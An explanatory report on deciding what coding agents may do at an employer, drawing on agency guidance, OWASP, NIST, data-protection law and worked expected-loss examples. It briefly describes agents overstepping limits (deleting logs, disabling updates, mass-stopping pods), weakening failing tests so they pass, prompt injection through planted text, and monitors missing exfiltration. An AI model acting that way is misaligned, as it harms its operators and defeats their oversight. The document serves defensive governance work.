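Published guidance consistently recommends giving a coding agent only the access its task needs, but it gives much less help with judging which tasks are too risky. Each employer therefore has to decide what its agents may do freely, what they must ask before doing, and what they may not do.

### The six-agency guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in other countries published joint guidance on all kinds of AI agents. They wrote it for governments, industry and critical infrastructure operators, and sorted the risks into five categories.

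| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity. | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings instead of only its user's. |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up badly. | A system checks a permission only at start-up, so an attacker can use it after it should have ended. |
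| Behaviour | The agent does something its operators did not intend, with or without an attacker. | An agent told to keep a system running switches off security updates because they require a restart. |
| Structural | A fault in one agent or tool spreads to others connected to it. | An agent picks a malicious tool whose name resembles a legitimate one. |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused the harm. | Several agents handle one payment, and their separate logs don't show where the error began. |

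These categories overlap. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider without special IT privileges asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, but the agent only followed instructions. Narrower write access would have prevented the deletion, as would checking whether the insider had the right to delete logs.

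The agencies' main advice is never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed at all, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent. They want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

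The six agencies don't define "low-risk", and other parts of their guidance seem to assume that agents will do more than low-risk work. For example, they recommend human approval before high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks should never attempt. The advice is consistent if approval is a safeguard for tasks that turn out to be riskier than expected. The agencies also ask for mechanisms that stop an agent from moving by itself from low-risk work to something riskier. Coding agents can easily do this, since an agent investigating a failing test may reach a database within a few commands.

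In the agencies' staged deployment, continuous evaluation determines when an agent's access should grow or shrink, but the agencies don't suggest how long a stage should last or how much success justifies the next one. A company could use a standard statistical approximation to decide how much success is enough. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. Ines's employer would need about 300 such tasks to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones in the next stage.

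The guidance also leaves it to the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when the agent needs human approval. An agent that decided for itself could fail to ask precisely when it had misjudged the danger. Claude Code's auto mode only partly follows this approach, because Anthropic and its customers write the rules but a model judges whether a particular command breaks them. The agencies accept automatic review in principle, and recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy. But they want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

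### What should be in place first

An appendix to the guidance lists security measures an organisation needs before introducing agents. Each role should have access only to the resources and operations it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. The organisation should also use a sandbox, manage the risks of outside software components and regularly test its incident response plan.

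Most of this is ordinary security work that would be worth doing even without agents, but it is unfinished in many places. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity for agents, notes that just-in-time access, meaning access granted only when someone needs it, is not yet universal. An employer that gives its staff permanent access to everything would have to fix that before it could meet the agencies' conditions for agents. PocketOS would have failed on the first item because its token was too broad.

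One item tells organisations to use only components that their owner fully understands, including the outside effects they may trigger. Nobody understands a language model that well, so a strict reading could rule out agents entirely. The agencies clearly don't intend this, since the rest of the guidance explains how to deploy agents.

### Where other guidance differs

OWASP writes for programmers and assumes that agents will do substantial development work. It recommends running them in a sandbox, limiting which commands they can use and blocking the network when a task doesn't need it. Much of its advice concerns the resulting code. Every change should have a human owner, and reviewers should check whether the agent deleted a failing test or weakened it until it passed. OWASP also recommends closely reviewing the instruction files that agents read in every session, because an attacker who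 altered one could steer all later work.

The clearest disagreement is over sensitive work. The six agencies would keep agents away from it, while OWASP recommends self-hosted tools, or tools cut off from outside networks, for classified, regulated or highly sensitive code. OWASP's solution deals mainly with disclosure. Running the model in-house keeps the code away from an outside provider, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting something important or writing a dangerous fault into the code.

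OWASP's advice on storing secrets is less convincing. It recommends keeping them in environment variables, vaults (services that release secrets on request) or encrypted stores instead of project files. But every command an agent runs receives its session's environment variables, so moving a password there may make it easier to reach. A vault is safer, provided it can be set to deny the agent access.

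NIST and the six agencies differ in how much they expect from human approval. The agencies list outgoing network connections among the actions that may need it. NIST warns that too many approval requests cause "consent fatigue", and compares this to attacks in which a thief sends login notifications until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. A coding agent constantly connects to the internet to download software and read documentation, so a prompt for each connection would train its user to approve requests without reading them. A company could address both concerns by approving a list of ordinary sites once and asking the user only about other sites. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a planned set of actions together.

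Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 as a guide to deploying agents responsibly, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The first of its four main parts covers assessing and limiting risks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies from organisations that had applied the framework. The update also covers third-party agents and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Case studies may help an employer more than another statement of least privilege, since they show what other organisations decided in practice.

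In the United States, the standards that could settle some of these questions are mostly unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. ("Super Intelligence" here means artificial intelligence; an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term.) By late October the project had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but listed no draft for agents.

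NIST's work on identity is at a similar stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, but the demonstration project was still only planned in November. That month, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) had already finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. Employers can use these guidelines to protect an agent's token, but NIST has not yet published a set of controls for the agent itself.

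### How far practice is from "low-risk only"

The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks did not match practice when it was published. In the same introduction, the six agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NCCoE, a NIST centre that works with industry, gives deploying code to production as an example of what businesses want AI to do next.

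Anthropic's published examples also include uses that are not obviously harmless. A team at Adobe uses agents in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and Nuro runs research agents overnight. Engineers at both companies review the finished code changes, which is safer than letting agents publish directly.

Anthropic describes a closer call on its own systems, in which an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An agent limited to low-risk tasks would not have had the permissions that made those commands dangerous.

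These examples come from an AI company and its chosen customers, so they don't show what a typical employer permits. But taken literally, "non-sensitive" would rule out much ordinary use too, because most companies treat their source code as confidential and a hosted agent sends parts of it to the model's provider. Few companies that have bought coding agents are likely to follow the advice that literally.

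It is more workable to judge the agent's permissions together with the task. An insurer's online claims form is important, but an agent that repairs it in an isolated copy with invented customer records can do little harm. The same repair becomes high-risk if the agent also has the password to the live database.

### From principles to a table

The six agencies advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but provide no scale. Ines's employer could start by listing what its agents do and asking, for each action, how much damage a mistake would cause, how likely one is, and whether anyone could undo it.

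People can easily underestimate how likely a mistake is because they tend to think about one action at a time. Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 actions. If the company's agents take 200 such actions a week, the company should expect the mistake about once a year. That risk may be acceptable when the result is a broken test, but not when it is the loss of every customer's claim.

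The employer then sorts its data into public, internal and restricted. Public data is already available to anyone. Internal data includes most source code and company documents. Restricted data includes customer records, credentials and anything a contract or law protects. The most sensitive data that an action reads, changes or sends determines which column of the table applies.

| If the action goes wrong | Public data | Internal data | Restricted data |
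|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is minor and easy to undo | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| The harm is serious, but someone can undo it | Ask | Ask | Refuse |
| The harm is serious and nobody can undo it | Ask | Refuse | Refuse |

The rows combine impact and reversibility. The employer accounts for likelihood by moving an action down one row when a mistake is more likely than usual, such as when the agent must choose among several databases with similar names.

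The agent may edit the code of the claims form without asking, because the code is internal and Ines can restore the old version from the repository.

Installing a software package that the project has never used is riskier, because the package can run a stranger's code on her laptop. If the package were malicious, the company would have to clean the machine and replace its credentials, so the table gives "ask". OWASP advises being suspicious of packages less than 30 days old, because attackers register package names that AI models are known to invent. Ines can check the package's age and origin before approving it.

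The agent might next try to send its changes to the main version of the code, which all her colleagues use. A bad change could interrupt their work, but they could reverse it, so the answer is again "ask". The best person to ask is a colleague who can review the change. Amazon now requires similar peer review for production access. The agent may send the same changes to a separate branch without asking, because that affects nobody else.

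The employer refuses the agent access to last month's claims spreadsheet, even though reading it would change nothing. The spreadsheet is restricted, and the agent would send what it read to the model's provider, which the company couldn't undo. The employer supplies invented claims for testing instead.

The last action is a change to the live claims database. Even with a tested backup, the harm could be serious and the data is restricted, so the table gives "refuse". The agent can still write the change and test it on a copy. A database administrator then reviews the change and runs it with credentials that the agent never receives.

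If the employer followed the six agencies' advice literally, it would probably keep only the two "allow" cells. It could also reasonably choose different answers. For example, a games studio might let an agent change a live leaderboard, while a hospital might deny it any access to patient records. With the table, staff can see these choices and challenge them before an agent acts.

Its one important weakness is that it rates actions separately. Opening a file and requesting a web page may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file. The employer therefore also has to check what an agent can combine in one session, as in Meta's Rule of Two.

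### Anthropic's default rules

Claude Code's auto mode comes with a published set of rules that an employer can compare with its own. Anthropic started with more than twenty default block rules in four groups:

- Destroying or leaking data covers actions such as overwriting the shared history of the code, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending internal data outside.
- Weakening security includes switching off logs, installing a lasting way into a machine and changing the agent's own permissions.
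- Crossing trust boundaries includes running code from outside repositories and searching stores of credentials for one that works.
- Bypassing review or affecting others covers sending changes straight to the main version, releasing software to production and altering jobs that the agent did not create.

The automatic reviewer checks an action against the block rules, then looks for an exception, and finally considers what the user asked for. The default exceptions are narrow, such as installing packages the project already lists and sending changes to the branch the agent is working on.

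The reviewer also needs a list of the systems that belong to the company. By default, only the repository in use is trusted, so the reviewer may treat an upload to the company's own storage as a leak. Administrators can add trusted code repositories, storage and internal services. A mistake in the list can disable the protection, because the reviewer no longer treats anything on it as external.

Anthropic's defaults match the insurer's table on most of the five actions, but not on opening the claims spreadsheet. In the design Anthropic published in March, file reads skip the reviewer, so the agent could open it without any check. An employer concerned about disclosure has to add a rule denying access to the file, or keep the file off the machine.

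Some rules, which Anthropic calls "hard denies", go further than an ordinary block because the reviewer should never approve the actions they cover, even when the user asks. Sending code or secrets to an outside service is one such action, and administrators can add others. Hard denies apply only in auto mode, so a user can get around them by switching to another mode or typing the command by hand. The reviewer is also a model, and it could fail to recognise that a command sends data out, as sometimes happened in Anthropic's March tests.

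To refuse an action completely, the employer should withhold the necessary credential or block the network connection, since both measures work in every mode.

### Settings and approved tools

Managed settings let an administrator apply the table to everyone who uses a product. In Claude Code, administrators can choose the starting mode, switch off auto mode or bypass mode, and add deny rules. Garner Health used these settings to give all 550 employees auto mode by default, and no longer relies on command lists that staff maintain by hand. OWASP still recommends such lists, which give predictable results but need constant upkeep. One broad entry, such as permission to run any Python program, can also make the rest of the list pointless.

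OpenAI similarly fixes the settings of Codex for its own staff. An administrator should test a setting before relying on it, because some have gaps. For example, GitHub Copilot's file exclusion doesn't cover agent mode. Strict settings also reduce the number of tasks agents complete.

Settings in one product don't affect another. If Ines's employer configures Claude Code carefully but lets staff install any program, an analyst can use a different agent. The company therefore also needs a list of approved agents, and a technical block on all others if it wants to enforce the list.

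Approved agents need their own lists of permitted tools. OWASP recommends approving each MCP server and recording exactly what its tools do, because the server's operator can change a tool after a company has approved it. A tool that only read a calendar when it was approved could later start sending the calendar's contents elsewhere. The six agencies likewise recommend approving particular versions of tools and rechecking them regularly. They would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

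### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

When an agent runs under Ines's account, the company can't tell from its logs whether she or the agent gave a command. NIST therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, credentials and permissions, all linked to the person or system that operates it.

In such an arrangement, an administrator might register the agent and the work it may do. When Ines starts the agent, it requests access to the claims website's repository from a central service. The service checks the company's rules and issues a token that works only for that repository and expires after an hour. The repository records that Ines's agent used the token on her behalf. NIST points out that established standards already support much of this, including OAuth 2.0, which lets people delegate limited access without sharing a password.

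The six agencies advise keeping a registry of permitted agents, denying access to any agent or key missing from it, and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. This could reveal an agent that somebody forgot to switch off, as well as some unauthorised use.

A short token lifetime mainly limits the damage from theft, because a leaked token soon expires. NIST describes a further protection that requires whoever presents a token to prove they also hold a secret key, so a copied token alone doesn't work. But neither measure stops the agent from misusing its own valid token, so the token's permissions still have to be narrow.

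Giving agents separate identities is harder on laptops than on company servers. NIST says many developers prefer to work locally. It expects local agents to remain common and suggests running them in a sandbox or a secured harness. Until an employer has set up separate identities, it can at least remove powerful credentials from the laptops where agents run.

### Logs and exceptions

A useful log records the tools an agent used, the information it retrieved and the commands it ran. The six agencies recommend storing logs where the agent can't alter them and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Complete logs can be enormous and repetitive, so the agencies also advise combining automated analysis with human review. OWASP also recommends recording who approved each change and which tool and model version produced it.

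The record of what the agent read matters when a company classifies an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions against its operator's limits, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. If a stranger used a bug report to tell Ines's agent to send out a password, that would be an attack, not a control incident. The command might look the same in both cases, so investigators would need to see the bug report to tell them apart. The agencies wrote these voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to organisations that use such agents. The practices include informing affected parties and the government, and sharing information publicly.

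Every policy will also need exceptions. Ines may have to let an agent repair damaged records in a copy of the claims database that contains real customer data. Her employer could grant access to that copy for one afternoon and record who approved it, why, and when the access ends. The six agencies recommend explicit time limits and a record of each grant when agents delegate access to each other, and the same practice suits exceptions for employees. In one of their scenarios, a company reviews an agent's permissions only at deployment, and an attacker later uses the agent's excessive access to approve payments.

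Old exceptions can survive in Claude Code as standing permissions that users have created. Auto mode only suspends the broadest of these, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. To prevent this, an administrator has to remove them or override them with a managed rule.

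## When should an organisation refuse access?

An organisation must refuse access when a law, a contract or a duty of confidentiality forbids it, however safely the agent behaves, so it makes sense to check for these prohibitions first. If none applies, the decision depends on whether the agent's benefit exceeds the loss the organisation can expect from it, and better safeguards can change the answer.

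### Grounds that a sandbox cannot remove

Data-protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If Ines's agent opens the claims spreadsheet and sends its contents to a hosted model, her insurer is the controller. The model's provider is a processor, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD).

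Article 28 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows a controller to use only processors that give sufficient guarantees of proper technical and organisational measures. The two must also have a binding written contract, which has to require the processor, among other things, to:

- handle the data only on the controller's documented instructions
- bind the people who handle it to confidentiality
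- obtain written authorisation before bringing in another processor
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- allow the controller to audit it.

The same duty applies in the European Union, as Ireland's regulator explains in the Data Protection Commission's *A Practical Guide to Controller-Processor Contracts*.

When an employee signs up for an agent with a private email address, the employer has no contract with the provider covering the personal data the agent handles. A sandbox doesn't replace that contract. It helps only if it keeps all personal data away from the agent, which in effect means refusing access to that data.

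Even with a signed contract, the AEPD tells controllers to check whether a provider will use the data for its own purposes, such as security or retraining its models. Such uses may be lawful, but the controller has to find out. It also has to check how long the provider keeps the data and whether the data leaves the country, and it has to tell the people concerned if a new company will receive their data. Running the agent entirely on the employer's own machines avoids the questions about outside companies, but the employer still has to follow the rest of the law.

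The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, holds organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. Its examples of poor implementation include agents connected to databases that their tasks don't require. Where personal data is involved, least privilege is therefore a data-protection concern as well as good security practice.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy computing services have further duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). A firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it relies on an outside provider. Before signing a contract, it must investigate the provider and assess the risks, including whether it would become too dependent on one company. It may use only providers that meet appropriate security standards, and it must keep a register of all its contracts with providers. Each contract must state where the provider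 will process and store data.

The rules are stricter for a service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must tell its supervisor about the planned contract, obtain rights to inspect and audit the provider, and have a tested plan for leaving the provider. If a vendor won't accept those terms, the firm can't use its agent for that function. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, expects firms to apply DORA's rules to language models, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, though BaFin's guidance isn't binding.

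Supervisors elsewhere also mostly apply existing rules, and none of those discussed here bans coding agents. APRA, which supervises Australian banks and insurers, wrote to firms in April 2026 that it would act more strongly against those that fail to control AI risks, and would pursue enforcement where appropriate. According to *APRA's AI letter*, by Clayton Utz, APRA expects controls against prompt injection and the manipulation of agents. APRA also found that firms had not adapted their identity and access management to non-human users. In the United States, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* includes coding agents among the types of agent that brokerage firms are beginning to explore. Ruppert works for FINRA, which oversees those firms, and he makes no new rules in the article but reminds firms that the existing ones apply.

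Professional secrecy rules can be harder to satisfy than data-protection law. Lawyers and doctors owe confidentiality to their clients and patients, and their employer usually can't waive it. The rules on whether a software provider may handle the material under a confidentiality agreement vary by country and profession, so a law firm should have a clear answer before it lets an agent open a client's file.

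A client's contract or a software licence may also forbid sharing material with anyone else, as with some licensed scientific code at the University of Iowa. Only the client or licence holder can lift that restriction.

An employer that distrusts a vendor can solve the problem itself by choosing another vendor or running a model on its own machines.

All these grounds concern particular data or a particular vendor. An insurer that is not allowed to send medical records to an AI company can usually still let an agent repair a web form using made-up customer data.

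### Weighing the benefit against the expected loss

Where nothing forbids access, it pays if

B > p × m × L

B is the yearly benefit of one developer's agent after its costs. p is the expected number of dangerous actions the agent attempts in a year, m is the share of those actions that the safeguards miss, and L is the average loss from each missed action.

As an invented example, let B be $20,000 and p be 0.1, or one dangerous attempt a year for every ten developers. If the only safeguard is a user who approves each action, the miss rate is 0.864, based on Anthropic's test of 1,053 people. Access then pays if the average loss is below 20,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.864), or about $231,000. The automatic reviewer missed 11% of the same commands, which raises the break-even loss to about $1.8 million.

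Other tests of the reviewer give different answers with the same B and p.

| Safeguard | Where the miss rate comes from | Miss rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | $231,000 |
| Automatic reviewer | The same commands | 11% | $1.8 million |
| Automatic reviewer | 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | 17% | $1.2 million |
| Automatic reviewer | Independent test with ambiguous requests | 81% | $247,000 |

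Access would be justified in every row of the table if the loss were $50,000, perhaps from cleaning up after a malicious package, but in none if it were $5 million, perhaps from leaked customer records. For losses in between, the decision depends on which safeguard the employer uses and which test results it trusts.

An employer can also lower L directly by removing a powerful credential or keeping backups where the agent can't delete them. Either step reduces the damage even from an action that every check misses. This is often easier than improving the checks, and it doesn't require knowing the miss rate.

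### Why the result is only a rough guide

Nobody knows p, because published incidents come without a count of the sessions that went well. It surely also differs between a web form and a cluster of servers. There is weak evidence from the payroll company Gusto, where Anthropic reports that the automatic reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. At that rate, a developer who ran 500 sessions a year would have about 50 with a blocked action.

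Some of those blocks were probably false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how many stopped something dangerous. If one in 500 sessions with a block involved a real danger, p would be roughly 0.1, as in the example. If one in 50 did, p would be about 1, and the break-even loss with the reviewer would fall from $1.8 million to about $182,000.

The miss rates may not apply to a company's own work either. Anthropic's testers and reviewer judged clearly dangerous commands, and the testers were working on someone else's code. An employer that takes m from this test has to count only clearly dangerous commands in p. If it also counts doubtful ones, which are harder to catch, it will probably underestimate the expected loss.

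A more subtle error comes from averaging each number separately. The most expensive mistakes may also be the ones that safeguards miss most often, for example because a command that deletes the live database looks just like one that deletes a test copy. Here is an invented case:

| Kind of dangerous action | Attempts a year | Share missed | Loss from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and cheap | 0.09 | 5% | $10,000 |
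| Rare and expensive | 0.01 | 65% | $5 million |

Working out the two rows separately and adding them gives an expected loss of about $32,500 a year, which exceeds the $20,000 benefit, so the employer should refuse. Using averages would give the wrong answer. The overall miss rate is again 11% and the average loss across all attempts is $509,000, so with 0.1 attempts a year the expected loss would be only about $5,600. The employer should therefore calculate the expected loss for each kind of action separately, starting with the most expensive.

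Expected loss, even when calculated correctly, is misleading if a single loss could end the business. Consider a company worth $50 million with 100 developers. Each developer's agent has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of attempting something that would destroy the company, and the safeguards miss 11% of such attempts. The expected loss is $5,500 per developer per year, so access is justified under the formula. But the company has a 1.1% chance of losing everything each year, and about a 10% chance over ten years.

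An investor with shares in a thousand companies might accept the risk that agent access will cause some of them to fail, because gains at the others would cover the losses. A company's own staff and customers can't offset its failure that way. Before granting access, an employer should decide the highest probability it will tolerate of a loss it couldn't survive. It should refuse any permission that would push the risk above that limit, whatever the benefit.

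### Request one: a personal agent linked to work mail

An analyst in the insurer's claims department wants to install a free personal agent on his work laptop and connect it to his work email. The agent would summarise messages and draft and send replies, using a hosted model on his personal account.

His mailbox contains customers' names, addresses and medical letters. The agent would pass them to a provider the insurer has no contract with, so the insurer has to refuse before considering any safeguards. The AEPD warns about employees who build their own agents outside their organisation's policies, because the tools are easy to set up and hide how complicated the consequences are.

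A contract with the provider would remove that obstacle but leave a security problem. The agent would have access to private data, read text from anyone who knows the analyst's address, and be able to send messages out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. According to the AEPD, an agent acting for its user might also agree to terms or enter into a contract by mistake or because of an attack.

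Approval prompts would help only if the analyst read every outgoing message carefully, which would take up much of the time he hoped to save. If he stopped reading them, the agent could send a medical letter to a stranger, and nobody could get it back. The ICO also warns that organisations may define the purposes of a general-purpose agent too broadly. A purpose such as "help with my email" covers almost anything that might arrive.

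The insurer should refuse. It could allow access later if it had a suitable contract and an agent that could read selected messages and save drafts but could not send mail, open links or load external images. Administrators would have to enforce those limits and block the agent's access to medical letters and password resets. The analyst would still need to check each draft before sending it, since text planted in a message could have led the agent to include another customer's details. Until these conditions are met, he could try the agent on a spare computer with invented messages.

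### Request two: a sandboxed agent with one repository

Ines's team asks for an agent that works in a virtual machine on a copy of the claims website's repository. The machine has no credentials for company systems. A firewall outside the machine allows connections only to the model's provider and to an internal store of approved software packages. Ines will review the agent's changes and send them to the shared repository herself.

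The insurer first checks what the repository contains. Source code normally includes no personal data, but an old test file may hold real claims, and the repository's history keeps copies of files deleted years ago. The insurer also confirms that its contract with the provider covers source code and that no licence forbids sharing any of the code.

Prompt injection remains possible because even an approved package can contain planted text. But the agent has no access to customer records and no password that works elsewhere, so the worst direct loss is probably disclosure of the source code. If that cost $100,000 and p were 0.1, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year, half the assumed $20,000 benefit, even if the safeguards missed every attempt.

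The sandbox will make the agent somewhat less useful. In the Boundary-Bench tests, agents' success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points under strict limits. If that reduced the benefit of access by a quarter, to $15,000, the benefit would still exceed the cost.

Faulty code is probably the larger remaining risk, and the team's normal review and testing have to catch it. If the agent produces more code than the team can review properly, the insurer should limit how much the agent submits.

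The insurer should approve this request. It would need to reconsider if someone added customer records to the repository, or if the provider changed how it stores or uses the code.

### Request three: administrator rights on production systems

The team that runs the insurer's servers wants an agent to repair outages at night. The team asks for the agent to have full administrator rights so that it never has to wait for a person.

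If the insurer is in the EU, its claims systems probably support a critical or important function. In that case, the insurer has to tell its supervisor about the planned contract and meet DORA's stricter terms on audits and leaving the provider. A large vendor may well accept those terms, so the law alone might not prevent the arrangement.

The possible loss is a bigger obstacle to granting access. An agent with administrator access could delete the claims database, the backups needed to restore it and the logs that would show what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say organisations should never grant this kind of broad access.

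The relevant benefit is also smaller, because the insurer should count only what full rights add to a safer arrangement. An agent that can read the logs but change nothing could find the cause of an outage and write the repair command for an on-call engineer to check and run. Suppose full rights would add $3,000 a year to the value of this arrangement by shortening outages. With the automatic reviewer and the same p, the break-even loss is about $273,000, and losing every customer's claims would almost certainly cost more.

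Some companies lose so much money during an outage that waiting half an hour for an engineer is a serious risk. They can let the agent restart a service or restore the previous version of the software without asking, if they have tested that both actions are safe to repeat and easy to undo. Neither action needs full administrator rights.

The insurer should refuse the request but offer read-only access and a short list of reversible repairs. It could extend the list one action at a time if:

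- the agent has its own identity and receives a credential for each repair that expires afterwards
- the backups are in an account that the agent can't reach, and staff have successfully restored data from them
- the agent has made a long series of similar repairs on a test copy without a serious failure
- a named person is responsible for the agent's actions and can stop it.

Even then, full administrator rights would be hard to justify, because the insurer could give each proven type of repair its own narrower permission.

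### What refusal costs

A company that refuses agents can get a good deal less work done. Anthropic reports that among adopters on its business plans, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Some also leave agents running overnight, which isn't practical when a person has to approve each step.

The 25% figure doesn't measure what a company loses by refusing an agent. The developers chose to use auto mode, and those with the most code to write may have been the most eager to try it. The comparison also appears to be with other Claude Code users, so it doesn't show how much developers would produce without any agent. Pull requests also vary in size, from a week's work to one corrected word, and some developers may divide their work into smaller pieces when an agent does the submitting.

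The benefit could still be larger than in the example. If a developer's output is worth $160,000 a year and a 25% increase is due entirely to agents, B is $40,000, and the break-even loss with the automatic reviewer rises to about $3.6 million. If only a fifth of the increase is due to agents, B is $8,000 and the break-even loss is about $727,000. An employer can narrow this range by giving agents to some teams before others and comparing their finished work. It would learn much less about p in the same period, because serious failures are rare.

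Refusing access can also lead staff to use AI secretly. *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, published by the consultancy DNV in March 2026, argues that an employer that refuses AI goes without the logs and access rules an approved tool would provide, and may be unable to investigate a leak.

But DNV directs this argument at employers who offer no approved alternative. If an insurer approves Ines's sandboxed agent but refuses the analyst's email agent, its developers have a legitimate option and the analyst doesn't. The insurer should therefore expect him to be tempted to use an agent without approval, and should look for a safer way to help with his email.

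The objection also matters less when the employer enforces a refusal by withholding a credential. The analyst can't give his agent a production password he doesn't have, though an engineer who has the password could still give it to an agent.

### Employees have the same access and also make mistakes

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on the engineer's broad permissions, which suggests a harder objection to refusing access. If an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same system, it seems inconsistent to trust the engineer and refuse the agent. Employees delete databases, open malicious attachments and send files to the wrong address, and few companies respond by removing everyone's access.

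Speed is one difference. An agent usually gets from a wrong idea to a destructive command faster than a person, who may hesitate or ask a colleague first. An agent can also take thousands of actions based on one wrong idea before anyone checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and recommend limiting their rate of activity to interrupt long-running tasks. Such limits, together with delayed deletion, remove much of this difference.

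The risk that an agent will obey planted text is a more lasting reason to refuse access. Employees fall for fraudulent emails, but Ines would probably not obey the instructions planted in the bug report, and attackers can't practise on a copy of her as they can on a copy of the agent her company uses.

Agents may also make the same mistakes as each other, because copies of one model share its weaknesses, whereas employees have different experience and tend to make different mistakes. After an update, a hundred agents might all begin to misunderstand the same instruction in the same week. The company may then face many losses at once instead of a few each year, which affects the reserves and backups it needs.

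Agents with the same weakness don't necessarily behave identically each time. The AEPD points out that a small change, such as a delay in a response from another system, can lead an agent to act differently. A company may therefore have a weakness in all its agents and still be unable to reproduce the failure when it investigates. But once it understands the weakness, it can block the action for every agent with one setting, which is much faster than correcting a habit among a hundred people.

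Employees are also accountable in ways that agents aren't. They can explain what they knew, and fear of losing a job or a professional licence gives them a reason to be careful. Ruppert adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that normal supervision depends on, and that they lack employees' tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer, for example, may know that an oddly named database is the live one, though nobody wrote it down. But the employer remains legally responsible whether an employee or an agent does the work, and a complete log of an agent's commands can be better evidence than an employee's memory.

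These differences justify giving an agent less access than an employee, especially where it reads strangers' text or works unattended. They don't show that agents cause more harm overall, and here the objection stands. If the insurer refuses an agent, somebody still has to do the work and will sometimes make mistakes. Let h be the expected number of equally costly mistakes that employees would make each year doing the same work themselves. Access then pays if

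B > (p × m − h) × L

With the automatic reviewer and p at 0.1, the agent causes 0.011 losses a year. If employees would cause 0.005 losses a year, the break-even loss rises from $1.8 million to about $3.3 million. If they would cause 0.011 or more, refusing the agent doesn't reduce the expected loss. Nobody has published a comparison of agents and employees on the same tasks with the same permissions, so an employer can't assume that employees are safer.

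Amazon's point also supports narrower access for people. If an agent could destroy the claims database with one mistaken command, so could an engineer with the same permanent rights. Peer review and short-lived credentials would protect the insurer against both.
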